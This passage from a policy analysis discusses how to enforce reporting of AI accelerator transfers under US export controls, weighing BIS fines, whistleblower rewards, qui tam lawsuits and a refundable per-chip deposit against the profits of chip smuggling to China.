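Large fines are the usual reason to report truthfully. Under US export law, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. Grunewald and Fist calculate that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. They also cite the $300 million fine BIS imposed on the hard-drive maker Seagate in 2023 for sales to Huawei.

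Whether such a fine deters anyone depends on the chance of being caught and on how BIS values the transaction. If a smuggler buys a B300 server for $550,000 and sells it in China for $3 million, the gain is $2.45 million. With a penalty of twice the sale price, or $6 million, smuggling loses money on average once the chance of being caught and fined exceeds about 41 percent. If BIS can prove only the original purchase price, the penalty is $1.1 million, and the smuggler would still make $1.35 million per server even if BIS caught every shipment.

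The threat of prison may deter the people involved more than a fine on a company with no assets. But severe penalties work badly for paperwork errors, because an owner who discovers that a report is late may hide it. BIS could charge a small, automatic fee for late reports and keep the heavy penalties for false ones.

Whistleblower rewards work on people who know about a fraud but do not profit much from it, such as the drivers, warehouse workers and bookkeepers needed for a scheme with thousands of dummy servers. Grunewald and Fist want rewards of 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays for tips about financial fraud. On a $200 million penalty, the reward would be $20 million to $60 million. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each.

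Senators from both parties introduced a bill in April 2025 to reward whistleblowers who report export violations, using a fund that would collect penalties and pay the rewards. Grunewald and Fist would let foreigners claim rewards too, since most violations probably take place abroad, and would limit rewards to violations above $1 million so that minor tips don't overwhelm BIS. A worker in Shenzhen would still take a serious personal risk by helping American investigators. If the smuggler's company is a shell with no assets, there may be no money for a reward unless the fund can use penalties from other cases.

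They also propose *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. In fiscal 2022, such suits produced about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion the government recovered under its main law against fraud on public programs. These suits would let a case go ahead even when BIS had no time for it. But a dealer could use them to harass a competitor over harmless mistakes, so Congress would need to limit them to serious violations.

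A refundable deposit would give ordinary owners a reason to remember to report transfers. For example, the first buyer could pay a $1,000 deposit on each accelerator and get it back when the next owner registered the serial number and paid the same deposit. The last owner would recover the money by proving that the chip had been destroyed. An operator with 10,000 accelerators would tie up $10 million, which at 8 percent interest would cost $80 per chip each year.

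The chance to recover $8,000 on a server wouldn't persuade a smuggler to give up a $2.45 million gain, but it is enough to make an honest seller call a buyer who hasn't registered. The buyer's registration is the second report of the transfer, which the CNAS draft lacks.
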